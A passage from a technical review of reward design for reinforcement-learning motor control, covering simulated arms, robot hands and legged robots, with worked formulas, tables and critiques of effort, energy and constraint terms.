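where $D$ is the distance to the target and $W$ is the target's width. At a distance of 30 centimetres, a target 10 centimetres wide has an index of 2, and one 2 centimetres wide has an index of 4.

### Smoothness as a goal or a by-product

In 1985, Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people plan a reach to minimise the hand's jerk (the rate of change of its acceleration), which some designers also penalise in policies. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* (2026) gives the solution. If the hand moves from $x_0$ to $x_f$ in $d$ seconds, and $\tau$ is the fraction of that time that has passed, then

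$$x = x_0 + (x_f-x_0)(10\tau^3-15\tau^4+6\tau^5), \qquad v = \frac{x_f-x_0}{d}\,30\,\tau^2(1-\tau)^2.$$

The speed is zero at both ends and peaks halfway, at 1.875 times the average, so a 30-centimetre reach that lasts 0.6 seconds peaks at about 94 centimetres per second. The sideways and forward parts of the movement follow the same curve, so the path is straight. The model describes only the hand, not the arm's weight or muscles. In *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, Katayama (2025) says the model reproduces the straight path and the bell-shaped speed curve, but proposes an alternative that minimises changes in muscle stress.

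Minimizing jerk doesn't explain how long a reach should take. The total squared jerk is $720D^2/d^5$, where $D$ is the distance and $d$ is the duration, so taking twice as long divides it by 32. If people minimized only jerk, they would always move as slowly as possible, much like the simulated pedestrians that saved energy by standing still.

Harris and Wolpert (1998), in *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning*, explained both smooth and careful movement with one assumption, that signals to the muscles contain random noise that grows with the signal's size. Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning* compares the result to the spread of darts around a bullseye.

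Suppose a movement needs pushes that add up to 10, and each push has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its size. A single push of 10 has an error of 1. Ten pushes of 1 have errors of 0.1 each, and because independent errors partly cancel, the total error is only about 0.32. A pointless push of 10 followed by one of −10 adds nothing to the movement on average, but it adds an error of 1.4. In general, the spread of endpoints is

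$$\text{variance} = k^2\sum_t w_t^2u_t^2,$$

where $u_t$ is the command at time $t$, $w_t$ is how far one unit of that command shifts the endpoint, and $k$ is the relative size of the noise (0.1 in the example).

Stronger commands scatter the hand more widely, and the formula for this scatter is the same as for a penalty on squared commands, except that the physics sets the weights. The designer doesn't have to subtract anything for effort, because a policy that moves violently misses more often and loses task reward. The policy also has a reason to slow down for small targets, because covering the same distance in half the time takes four times the acceleration, which requires stronger commands.

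Noise discourages violent movements only if it grows with the command. If the random error were the same for every push, gentle pushes would be no more accurate than violent ones. The noise also restrains the policy only to the extent that the task requires accuracy, so the policy can still throw the hand at a target as wide as a door.

### Forty-eight simulated arms

Charaja, Wochner and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Realistic Arm Movements in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much penalties, noise and the task each contribute to realistic movement. They trained policies in MuJoCo to control an arm with two joints and six muscles that moves in a vertical plane. Every policy loses reward at each step until it completes the reach, which encourages fast reaches.

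The researchers defined a completed reach in three ways. The hand had to be within a set distance of the target, or also be moving at less than 20 centimetres per second, or also be accelerating at less than 10 centimetres per second squared. For each definition they trained a baseline, a version with noise, a version with costs and a version with both, at four target sizes. That makes 48 policies, one for each combination. The full reward is

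$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{time}} - 0.8\,\frac{\text{effort}+8\,\text{jerk}+\text{work}}{10}.$$

The time term $r_{\text{time}}$ is −1 until the reach is complete and 0 afterwards. Effort is the average muscle command, and work is mechanical power at the joints. The researchers scaled each penalty by the largest value they had observed.

They then scored the movements on four features of human reaching: a straight path, a bell-shaped speed curve, the three-phase muscle pattern and Fitts's law. The table shows how many of the four target sizes produced the three-phase muscle pattern, and how closely the speed curve fitted a bell shape, averaged over the target sizes (1 is a perfect fit).

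| Version | Pattern, position only | Pattern, speed limit | Pattern, speed and acceleration limits | Bell curve, speed limit | Bell curve, speed and acceleration limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Noise | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Costs | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Noise and costs | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

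When only position counted, the hand was still moving fast when it arrived. Its speed never fell to a tenth of the peak, so the researchers couldn't calculate a bell-curve score. Requiring the hand to slow down made the biggest difference, even without noise or penalties. To arrive slowly, the arm must brake with the opposing muscle, which makes its speed fall after the peak. Position alone described the task poorly, since a person reaching for a cup also has to stop at it.

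Charaja and colleagues conclude that combining noise, costs and both limits produces the most realistic movement. That combination had the best bell curve, but noise alone didn't improve on the baseline, and costs alone barely did. Each combination had only one policy, so random variation in training could explain differences this small.

The other two scores hardly distinguish the policies. Every path was close to straight, with scores of 0.91 or more. For Fitts's law, the correlation between movement time and difficulty was above 0.9 for every version, but a very crude movement would pass this test too. Over the test distance of 63 centimetres, a hand that moved at constant speed and stopped at the edge of each target would score 0.94, because a larger target has a nearer edge and takes less time to reach. The combination that the researchers recommend scored 0.93, the lowest of all twelve.

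The experiment is also a weak test of Harris and Wolpert's explanation. The noise turns a muscle command $u$ into $(1+\eta_1)u+\eta_2$, with standard deviations of 0.103 for $\eta_1$ and 0.185 for $\eta_2$. If a full command is 1, the total noise rises only from 0.185 for an idle muscle to 0.212 for a fully driven one. Most of the noise is therefore constant, which gives the policy little incentive to use smaller commands.

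### When almost any cost helps

An earlier experiment seems to show a much larger benefit from costs. Flageat, Arulkumaran and Bharath (2020), in *Incorporating Human Priors into Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, trained a simulated three-joint robot arm to reach targets in a plane. They tried five costs, one at a time: on duration, energy, distance from the straight path, changes in the hand's velocity (smoothness) and changes in the joints' velocities (continuity). These are averages over a grid of targets, with a weight of 0.1 on each cost:

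| Agent | Time per unit of distance | Path length (direct path = 1) | Peaks in speed | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.36 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.018 |
| No added cost | 1.03 | 3.82 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| Duration | 0.49 | 3.53 | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Directness | 0.50 | 2.96 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Energy | 0.47 | 2.97 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Smoothness | 0.58 | 3.44 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| Continuity | 0.50 | 3.22 | 1.8 | 0.02 |

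Every penalty made the arm quicker and steadier, including on measures that the penalty didn't target. The energy penalty reduced reach time slightly more than the duration penalty did. A few very bad reaches probably account for much of the improvement in jerk, since individual jerk values ranged from 0 to 800 without an added penalty. All the arms still took paths about three times as long as the direct path, while people's paths are about 20 per cent longer than the direct path.

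Flageat and colleagues also tried adding the penalties only after training, to an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the arm. This worked less well. The duration penalty had no effect, perhaps because the agent planned too few steps ahead to account for the total time.

### Effort as an optional term

Researchers who study how people use computers train simulated arms to test interfaces before people use them. Each policy can take 12 to 72 hours to train, so finding reward weights by trial and error is slow. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 60 policies to find out which reward terms matter when an arm has to press coloured buttons. Later that year, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 517 policies and five tasks.

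The main experiments use an arm with 26 muscles. In the button task, the policy has four seconds to press the button whose colour appears on a display. In the pointing task, it has to hold the fingertip inside a sphere for half a second, and in the tracking task it has to follow a moving sphere for ten seconds. The reward at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{bonus}}f_{\text{bonus}} - w_{\text{distance}}f_{\text{distance}} - w_{\text{effort}}f_{\text{effort}},$$

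where the bonus rewards success and the distance term penalises the gap between the fingertip and the target. All four of the effort measures they compared penalise muscle commands. One stops there, and the others add changes in torque, joint acceleration, or the jerk and work terms from the 2024 study.

| Reward terms | Buttons | Pointing | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Presses mostly the green button | Reaches only targets near the starting position | Follows accurately |
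| Distance | Touches buttons from the side | Hovers near the sphere's edge | Stays close but trembles |
| Bonus and effort | Doesn't move | Doesn't move | Depends on the effort measure |
| Distance and effort | Mostly fails | Hovers or stops short | Mostly stays close |
| Bonus and distance | Nearly always succeeds | Succeeds at least 90% of the time | Stays close, sometimes outside the sphere |

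For button pressing and pointing, the arm needed both a distance term to guide it towards the target and a bonus for completing the task. In tracking, the policy can collect the bonus at every step, so the bonus also guides it towards the target. With an effort term added to the bonus and distance terms, the arm could succeed in all three tasks, but some combinations failed. Arms trained without an effort term weren't consistently faster.

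An effort term sometimes improved the movement. With two of the three distance formulas and no effort term, the arm pressed the red button with the base of its finger or the back of its hand, often needing several attempts. A large enough effort weight stopped this, as did switching to the third distance formula without an effort term.

The choice of distance formula seems to matter because each one rewards progress at a different stage of the reach. With $x$ as the distance in metres, these are the improvements in reward per step:

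| Distance penalty | Moving from 50 to 40 cm away | Closing the last 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $x^2$ | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| $(1-e^{-10x})/10$ | 0.001 | 0.039 |

The exponential formula adds almost no reward when a distant hand starts moving towards the target, so even a modest effort penalty can outweigh the gain. Consistent with this, arms with the exponential formula and a penalty on torque changes or joint acceleration did worse than arms with the plain distance. The squared formula adds little reward for closing the last few centimetres, and the arms trained with it pressed the buttons considerably more slowly.

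Selder and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the button task without an effort term, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave perfect success, although training took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success without an effort term. Success was more sensitive to the effort weight, which they varied from 0.05 to 20 with a distance weight of 1 and a bonus weight of 8. Success tended to fall at effort weights of 2 or more, depending on the effort measure, and above 10 three of the four measures prevented the arm from completing the task. Below 0.2, the arm could get stuck in awkward movement patterns.

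The plain penalty on squared muscle commands worked across the widest range of weights. This may be partly because the measures differ in scale, so a weight of 1 subtracts a different amount of reward under each.

One recommendation is to start with reward terms for distance and a bonus, and to add an effort term only if the arm trembles or moves erratically. On a keyboard task, this recipe gave an error rate of at most 10 per cent after 2 million training steps. An earlier project had needed 5 million steps and two-stage training to get below 10 per cent. With an effort term, the error rate was below 20 per cent. In the fifth task, the arm parked a toy car with a joystick, and it succeeded every time without an effort term.

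They also warn against "band-aid fixes", in which a designer adds a new penalty for each unwanted behaviour. The reward then becomes complicated and fits only the cases the designer has already seen. They didn't test this by adding many penalties, but the time needed for tuning supports their warning. Trying every combination of three weights for each of five penalties takes 243 training runs, or about four months at 12 hours each if they run one after another.

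### Stiff fingers

Hands are harder to penalise sensibly, because gripping takes force even when nothing moves. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, worked with simulated Shadow Hands, robot hands with 24 joints each. Policies trained on task reward often twisted or overstretched the fingers. The researchers compared two remedies, and the simpler was an added penalty with two parts,

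$$c_5\lVert\tau\rVert^2 + c_6\,\tau^{\mathsf T}\dot q,$$

where $\tau$ is the joint torques and $\dot q$ the joint speeds. They set the coefficients to 0.01 and 0.02 times the size of the task reward.

The other remedy was to learn the penalty from people. Five people watched pairs of videos of the same task and chose the more human-like one, or answered "not sure". The researchers trained a neural network, the *reward model*, to give each short stretch of movement a score $s$ that predicts these choices:

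$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

A lead of 1 point, for example, means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The reward model takes as input only the finger joints and their commands over a third of a second, so it can work across tasks. In each of four cycles, Ding and colleagues added its score to the task reward, trained the policies further, and collected 1,000 new comparisons.

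These are the success rates on the four tasks where they tried both remedies:

| Task | Task reward only | Torque and energy penalties | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch an object | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Hand over an object | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Handle a pen | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The penalties reduced needless movement but made the joints stiffer. In the bottle task, the fingers stayed almost straight and never removed the cap, probably because the squared-torque term also penalises a firm grip. In the catching and handover tasks, the penalties and the reward model did about equally well. The researchers tried only one pair of coefficients, so a lighter penalty might have allowed a firm grip. The comparison favours the reward model, because the policies trained with it received extra training. Even the policies in the first column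 had a small penalty on squared actions.

After the fourth cycle, the five people preferred the policies trained with the reward model in 35.7 per cent of comparisons, preferred the original ones in 13.4 per cent, and were unsure in the other 50.9 per cent. The same people's choices had trained the reward model, so the result shows that it learned their taste but doesn't show that others would agree. Average success across 17 tasks also fell from 55 to 47 per cent. Nobody compared videos of the penalised hands with videos of the preference-trained ones, so the only evidence that penalties looked less human is the researchers' description of the stiff and twisted fingers.

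### Why the results differ

The costs helped Flageat's arm on almost every measure, the effort term was optional for Selder's, and penalties ruined two of Ding's four tasks. Much of this difference probably comes from the rest of the reward. Flageat's task reward added up to 1 for any successful reach, however indirect, so only discounting and the added cost favored a direct path. Selder's arm already lost reward at every step it spent away from the target, and Charaja's lost reward until it arrived, so an effort term had less to correct. In Ding's bottle task, the penalty applied to the force the hand needed.

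Effort should matter more when the task leaves several good options. Charaja and colleagues cite earlier work with targets that a person may touch anywhere, such as a line or surface. Different cost functions produced clearly different paths to these targets, but not to single points. A requirement to stop can make an arm brake, but it doesn't determine where along a long bar the hand should touch.

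It remains unclear how far noise can replace an effort penalty. Selder and colleagues support their advice with a 2021 simulation by Florian Fischer and colleagues, in which an arm obeyed Fitts's law without an effort term. According to Charaja and colleagues, that simulation included both constant and command-dependent noise. The arm may have learned to move sensibly because the noise from violent commands made it miss. A better test would vary only the command-dependent noise, keep it large compared with the constant noise, and train several policies at each noise level.

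The studies also judged human-likeness in different ways:

| Study | Basis for judging the movement | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Charaja and colleagues | Four scores for known features of reaching | No recordings of people doing the same task |
| Flageat and colleagues | Measures of speed, path and smoothness | Average values from earlier studies |
| Selder and colleagues | Mostly the researchers' own viewing of videos | None |
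| Ding and colleagues | Choices between videos by five people | The viewers' idea of a human hand |

None of these methods would reliably detect an arm that holds its elbow too high or keeps opposing muscles tense while the fingertip moves well. Charaja and colleagues examined muscle activity, but only the order in which the muscles fired. The load on the shoulder matters more than the success rate to someone who wants to know whether a virtual-reality menu will tire its users. Selder's button and pointing episodes lasted at most 40 seconds, and the arm started each one rested.

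## Walking robots

A walking robot's motors overheat, its battery runs down, its joints hit their stops and its gears wear out. The simulator it learns in usually leaves out most of these limits, so designers put them into the reward, alongside terms that only express how they would like the robot to walk. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) penalise energy use, oscillation, heavy impacts and jerky actions in a 100 kg humanoid, and give transfer to hardware as their reason.

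### One reward, line by line

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy that makes the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, follow speed and turning commands. The reward has 19 terms. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz explain only some of them, so the last column is partly based on judgement.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Closeness to the commanded speed | 5 | Task |
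| Turning | Closeness to the commanded turning rate | 5 | Task |
| Gait | Whether paired feet land together and the others alternate | 10 | Taste |
| Time in the air | How long each foot stays up, beyond 0.175 seconds | 5 | Taste |
| Foot clearance | Foot height, with a target of 8 cm | 5 | Taste and terrain |
| Joint position limit | Joints beyond their permitted range | −100 | Physical limit |
| Joint speed limit | Joints above their top speed | −10 | Physical limit |
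| Thigh contact | Thighs touching something | −10 | Balance and wear |
| Calf contact | Calves touching something | −1 | Balance and wear |
| Foot force | Squared force on each foot | −0.00002 | Wear |
| Foot slip | Speed of a foot that is on the ground | −1 | Balance and wear |
| Joint torque | Torque of the motors | −0.0005 | Heat and battery |
| Joint acceleration | Acceleration of the joints | −0.0002 | Wear |
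| Joint speed | Speed of the joints | −0.015 | Wear and taste |
| Action change | Difference between successive commands | −1.5 | Jitter |
| Body tilt | Departure from a level body | −5 | Mostly taste |
| Body motion | Rolling and pitching | −2 | Mostly taste |
| Joint deviation | Distance from the normal standing pose | −0.75 | Taste |
| Uneven steps | Differences in time in the air between feet | −1 | Taste |

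Only the two joint limits describe things the machine can't do, and even these can be exceeded at a loss of reward. One joint out of range for one step subtracts 100 points, as much as perfect speed and turning add in ten steps (a fifth of a second). Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose such a large weight because earlier policies hit the joint limits for single steps.

The wear terms are softer, and one of them penalises the square of the force on each foot, so the robot loses few points for ordinary walking and many more for stamping. It loses 0.14 points when two feet carry 60 newtons each, and 5 points when one foot lands with 500 newtons. The researchers added this term to lower the risk of damage. They also penalised calf contact because the robot used to scrape its calves on the ground when it walked backwards.

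The reward gives little weight to saving energy. With every motor at 10 newton metres, the torque penalty is at most 0.06, compared with 10 for a correct gait. No term multiplies torque by speed, so the reward doesn't measure power.

The reward term for keeping the body level shows how a preference can be mistaken for a limit. Staying level makes sense on a flat floor, but a robot climbing a ramp, as the researchers' robot did, has to tilt or bend its legs unevenly.

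Some of the published formulas can't be what the program computes. For example, the term for uneven steps sums $t_i - t_j$ over every pair of feet, which always gives zero because $t_i - t_j$ and $t_j - t_i$ cancel. The program presumably uses absolute differences.

The policy worked on the real robot without further training. It followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller, reached 2 metres per second, and recovered from three increasingly hard kicks. The researchers did not remove any of the terms to see which ones mattered. The simulator also contributed to this success. Policies had serious trouble on hardware until the researchers recorded the real motors and trained a small network to reproduce their torque.

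### Letting energy choose the gait

The largest positive weight in that reward is for a gait the designers chose in advance. Fu, Kumar and colleagues had earlier let an energy term determine the gait in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), and their four-legged robot learned different gaits at different speeds.

This shows that a designer doesn't have to program a change of gait. For that body, penalizing energy use and requiring different speeds was enough. The result also makes it more plausible that animals change gait to save energy, since one simple cause can produce the pattern.

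The robot experiment doesn't show that animals change gait to save energy. A limit on the force in each leg, or a need for stability, might produce the same changes, and an experiment with a robot trained only to save energy can't rule those out. The robot's reward also counts work at the motors, whereas an animal uses metabolic energy and its tendons store and return some of the work. To test the idea on animals, researchers would have to change how much energy each gait uses, for example by adding a load, and see whether the switching speed changes as predicted.

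Two later studies of humanoid robots suggest caution about how closely energy-saving gaits resemble natural ones. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated robot to walk efficiently and measured how much of the positive work each leg joint did. The ankles did 5 per cent, the knees 34 and the hips 61. In people, the ankles and the hips each do roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, found that a small humanoid trained to save energy straightened its knees, as people do, but didn't roll from heel to toe. They think rolling would have taken this robot more energy because of how its legs are built. Training a robot to save energy seems to produce a gait that is efficient for its particular body, so the gait resembles an animal's only as far as the body does.

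### Three formulas for a knee

"Energy" again depends on the formula. Let $\tau$ be the torque at a joint and $\dot q$ its speed. Designers of robots mostly penalise one of these:

$$\text{absolute power } |\tau\dot q|, \qquad \text{positive power } \max(0,\tau\dot q), \qquad \text{squared torque } \tau^2.$$

Suppose a robot lands and its knee bends under the load. The motor resists with 10 newton metres of torque while the joint turns the other way at 2 radians per second, so the knee absorbs 20 watts.

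| What the knee does | Torque | Speed | Absolute power | Positive power | Squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes off | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Absorbs a landing | 10 | −2 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Holds still while bent | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Absorbs 20 watts at a higher speed | 2 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Squared torque is the best measure of how much a motor heats up. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so a knee motor holding still produces as much heat as one pushing with the same torque. The battery supplies the energy lost as heat as well as the energy for any positive work. When the knee absorbs energy, some motors can return part of it to the battery. Squared torque doesn't account for the work or the returned energy, because it depends only on torque.

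Choi and colleagues argue that the penalty should count only positive work. Joints have to absorb energy at every step, when the body's weight passes from one leg to the other, and a humanoid also needs absorption to steady its torso. A penalty on absolute power discourages this absorption as much as pushing.

That is correct at any one moment, but less so over a whole walk. On level ground at a steady speed, the energy that the motors put in must equal what they absorb plus what the robot loses elsewhere, for example in foot impacts:

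$$W^+ = W^- + L.$$

If the knee absorbs 20 joules at each landing, the motors have to replace those 20 joules before the next one, and a penalty on positive work counts them then. Penalising positive work therefore amounts to penalising $W^- + L$, where $W^-$ is the energy absorbed by braking and $L$ is the other losses, while penalising absolute work amounts to penalising $2W^- + L$. The positive-work penalty still counts braking, but gives it half as much weight relative to the losses as the absolute-work penalty does.

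### Learning to walk downhill on a flat floor

Choi and colleagues combined the positive-work penalty with simulated downhill walking. Simple legged machines can walk down a gentle slope without motors because gravity replaces the energy they lose at each step. To imitate a slope early in training, the researchers kept the floor flat and tilted gravity forward by 5 degrees for a simulated Unitree G1, the same humanoid that played tag. They also rewarded any speed within a broad band. Later in training, they reduced the tilt, the width of the speed band and the penalty to zero together, and the robot finished learning under normal gravity with an ordinary reward.

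They measured efficiency by the *cost of transport*, which is energy divided by weight and distance:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{W^+ + W^-}{m\,g\,d}$$

These are the results at 1 metre per second, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Positive part | Negative part | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.327 | 0.121 | 0.449 | |
| Speed band | 0.325 | 0.124 | 0.449 | None |
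| Speed band and tilt | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.439 | −2.1% |
| Speed band and positive-work penalty | 0.300 | 0.122 | 0.422 | −5.9% |
| All three | 0.284 | 0.121 | 0.405 | −9.7% |

The saving grew with speed, from 6.8 per cent at 0.5 metres per second to 15.2 per cent at 2 metres per second, and the robot followed its commands as well as before. Almost all of the saving came from reduced positive work. Based on the balance above, losses outside the motors fell by about a fifth, from 0.206 to 0.162, which suggests that the robot's feet landed more gently or slipped less.

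With the tilt but no speed band, the positive-work penalty led some policies to shuffle forward on one leg, far from the commanded speed, and others to walk with much higher energy use. Like the simulated pedestrians that stood still, the robot needed a separate incentive to move properly. The researchers also had to remove the tilt before training ended, because leaving it on throughout doubled the energy use at 2 metres per second.

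The hardware results are weaker. On the real robot, the scheme reduced the energy used to walk forward by 4.5 per cent, which is within the variation between trials. When the training reward also favoured movements that resembled recorded human walks, the scheme saved 16.3 per cent going forward and 17 per cent going sideways, but nothing going backward. Each figure compares single policies over a few short walks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish that the penalty should ignore negative work, because they never compared it with an absolute-power penalty of matching size.

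### ECO: a limit in joules

Huang and colleagues first tried a penalty on absolute power with their robot, BRUCE, which is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. They tested nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, but none gave an acceptable balance between energy use and stability. The low weights didn't reduce energy use enough, and the high ones made the robot fall often.

They then took energy out of the reward and made it a constraint. Training maximises the rest of the reward subject to

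$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_j |\tau_j\dot q_j|\Big] \le b_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{asymmetry}] \le 0.05.$$

To measure asymmetry, the program mirrors the policy's observations, swaps left and right in the resulting action, and takes the squared difference between that and the policy's original action. Without the limit on asymmetry, the walk looked unnatural. As in the constrained method for game agents, the program adjusts a multiplier for each limit during training. Both multipliers start at zero.

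For a speed of 0.1 metres per second, the limit was 60 joules over a 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. The 60 joules is presumably the undiscounted sum, because the formula discounts energy by a factor of 0.9 every hundredth of a second, which doesn't fit a limit on a 24-second total.

The limit still has to be tuned, although it is set in joules. The team knew that the penalised policy used about 100 joules, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and kept the lowest at which the robot learned to stay up about as quickly as before. Each search took about four hours. The right limit also depends on the speed, and at 0.2 metres per second they had to raise it to 80 joules.

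The comparison included a model predictive controller (MPC), which plans each movement with a simplified model of the body, and PPO with the energy penalty. These are the average powers of the motors, in watts:

| Test | MPC | PPO with penalty | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo simulator, target 0.1 m/s | 9.27 | 3.15 | 2.37 |
| Gazebo simulator, target 0.2 m/s | 10.86 | 5.18 | 3.51 |
| Real robot, about 0.12 m/s | 9.12 | 3.91 | 1.75 |

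On the real robot, ECO used less than half as much power as the penalised policy and about a fifth as much as MPC. Huang and colleagues report that MPC used about six times as much power as ECO, but they took that figure from a graph of a single run, and the ratio of the averages over ten runs is 5.2. With ECO, the robot also took lighter steps and bobbed up and down less. In simulated tests, ECO resisted pushes better than MPC and about as well as PPO.

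These figures measure mechanical power at the joints rather than power drawn from the battery, so they leave out the heat from holding a pose. The limit also didn't hold exactly in another simulator, Gazebo, where the policy used 3.51 watts at 0.2 metres per second against a limit of 3.3.

The reason the penalty failed is less clear. A fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would rank finished policies in nearly the same way as the constraint does, so a good weight may well exist. The difference probably arises during training. A multiplier that starts at zero lets the robot learn to walk before energy use is heavily penalized, which also helped the muscle-driven walkers and the smoothed policies described earlier. Huang and colleagues didn't try a penalty whose weight rises on a schedule, which would have separated the two explanations.

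### Too many limits at once

If constraints are easier to set than penalty weights, a designer might replace every penalty with a constraint. Earlier teams had done much of this for four-legged robots. Huang and colleagues tried it on BRUCE, adding limits on self-collision, foot speed during ground contact, and foot clearance.

With all five constraints, the robot fell much sooner, and no method satisfied the limit on self-collision. Dropping that limit helped a little with energy. Dropping the limit on foot speed as well helped the robot stay up longer, but it never did as well as with two constraints.

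Huang and colleagues had taken the three new limits from values the two-constraint policy already reached, so a policy that roughly met all five limits existed, but training failed to find it. The researchers suggest several reasons. The costs differ greatly in size, so the network that predicts them learns the small ones slowly. It's also hard to tell from joint angles alone whether two legs are about to collide. And a humanoid balances on a much smaller area than a four-legged robot, so training has fewer workable movements to explore.

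The constrained methods ECO, IPO and P3O all failed to meet the limit on foot speed, though ECO came closest.

### Ending the reward at random

Constraints as Terminations, an earlier method for legged robots, handles long lists of limits without a multiplier for each. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, it loses all its future reward with some probability $d$. For each limit $i$, the program takes the current excess $c_i$, divides it by the largest excess seen recently, and multiplies by a maximum probability $p_i$:

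$$d = \max_i\ p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

If a knee exceeds its torque limit by 5 newton metres, the largest recent excess is 10, and $p_i$ is 0.25, then $d$ is 0.125. The program multiplies the reward for that step and every later one by the expected value, $1-d = 0.875$, so it doesn't have to draw a random outcome. Ten such steps in a row leave about a quarter of the reward.

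Setting $p_i$ to 1 gives a *hard* limit, because a policy loses all reward after the worst violation, however much it would gain from that violation. A lower value gives a *soft* limit, which the policy may break slightly if doing so brings enough reward. The formula takes a maximum, so only the worst violation counts at each step, and a robot that is already far over one limit can break another without further penalty.

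The method encourages violations when rewards are negative. If penalties outweigh the task reward and the reward for a step is −2, a violation with $d = 0.5$ changes it to −1, so the robot gains a point by breaking the limit. The gain is larger when future rewards are counted. A policy that expects −2 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a total of −200 ahead of it, and one violation cuts this to −100. A hard violation cuts it to zero, the best result available. The humanoid that does best by falling over at once has the same problem, but here the robot avoids further penalties by breaking a safety rule that the designer added.

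### A robot for the Moon

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, avoid this by making every term positive. Their simulated robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back. It has to walk up to a target under lunar gravity and place its hand there at a given angle. Where other designers subtract power, they add a reward for low power:

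$$r_{\text{power}} = w\,e^{-P/\mu}$$

Here $P$ is absolute mechanical power, $w$ is a weight, and $\mu$ is half the nominal peak power of the motors. With $w = 1$, a robot earns 1 at rest, 0.37 at half power, and 0.14 at full power. Smoothness and stability are treated in the same way.

If a step has a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 3, its total is −2. A violation that halves the total raises it to −1, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. In the positive version, breaking a limit can only lower the reward. If the robot is at half power, the total is 1 + 0.37 = 1.37, and the same violation cuts it to 0.68.

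Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also object that the factor $1-d$ shrinks a penalty exactly when the robot breaks a limit, even though high power and broken torque limits tend to occur together. This matters less while the total is positive. A step with a task reward of 3 and a penalty of 2 is worth 1, and a violation still cuts it to 0.5. A large enough constant bonus would also keep the total positive, provided the penalties had a maximum. The exponential also has a drawback, which is that it flattens out at high power. Cutting power from 100 to 90 per cent of the peak earns only 0.03, while cutting it from 10 per cent to zero earns 0.18, so the most wasteful policies gain the least from improving.

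The robot's hard limits cover falls, heavy foot impacts, and contact with anything but the feet. On the Moon, a hard footfall can throw the robot off the ground, and it has no control until it lands. The soft limits have a maximum probability of 0.25, which the researchers raised from 0.05 during training so that the policy didn't become timid too early. To see what the soft limits did, they trained another policy with only the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of time that each policy spent over each soft limit:

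| Soft limit | All limits | Hard limits only |
|---|---|---|
| Hip torque | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 |
| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 |
| Distance from normal leg pose | 6.45 | 38.60 |
| Stumbling | 0 | 3.42 |
| Foot slip | 2.52 | 4.27 |

The policy with all the limits never broke a hard limit in 5,000 episodes. It did exceed the body-speed limit fairly often, because that limit is soft and can conflict with reaching the target. Targets can be 2.5 metres away and episodes last 10 seconds, so a robot that obeys the limit of 0.25 metres per second can reach the furthest targets only by walking at exactly that speed the whole time.

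The table measures how long the robot broke a limit, not by how much. The researchers didn't train a version with ordinary penalties, so the table doesn't test the positive rewards, and the case for them rests on the arithmetic. All of this work was done in simulation.

### Olaf's neck

*Olaf* (2025), by Müller, Knoop and colleagues at Disney, describes a walking robot version of the animated snowman that is 89 cm tall and weighs 15 kg. The robot has a large, heavy head, but its thin neck only has room for small motors, and its costume traps heat. In early tests, the neck motors frequently overheated.

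The policy receives the motor temperatures as part of its observation, and the simulator computes how they change:

$$\dot T = -0.038\,(T - 43.9) + 0.377\,\tau^2$$

The team modelled motor temperature with a formula in which the motor cools towards 43.9 °C and heats up in proportion to the square of its torque. They fitted the formula's three parameters to 20 minutes of recordings. On a separate 10-minute run, it predicted temperatures with an average error of 1.9 °C.

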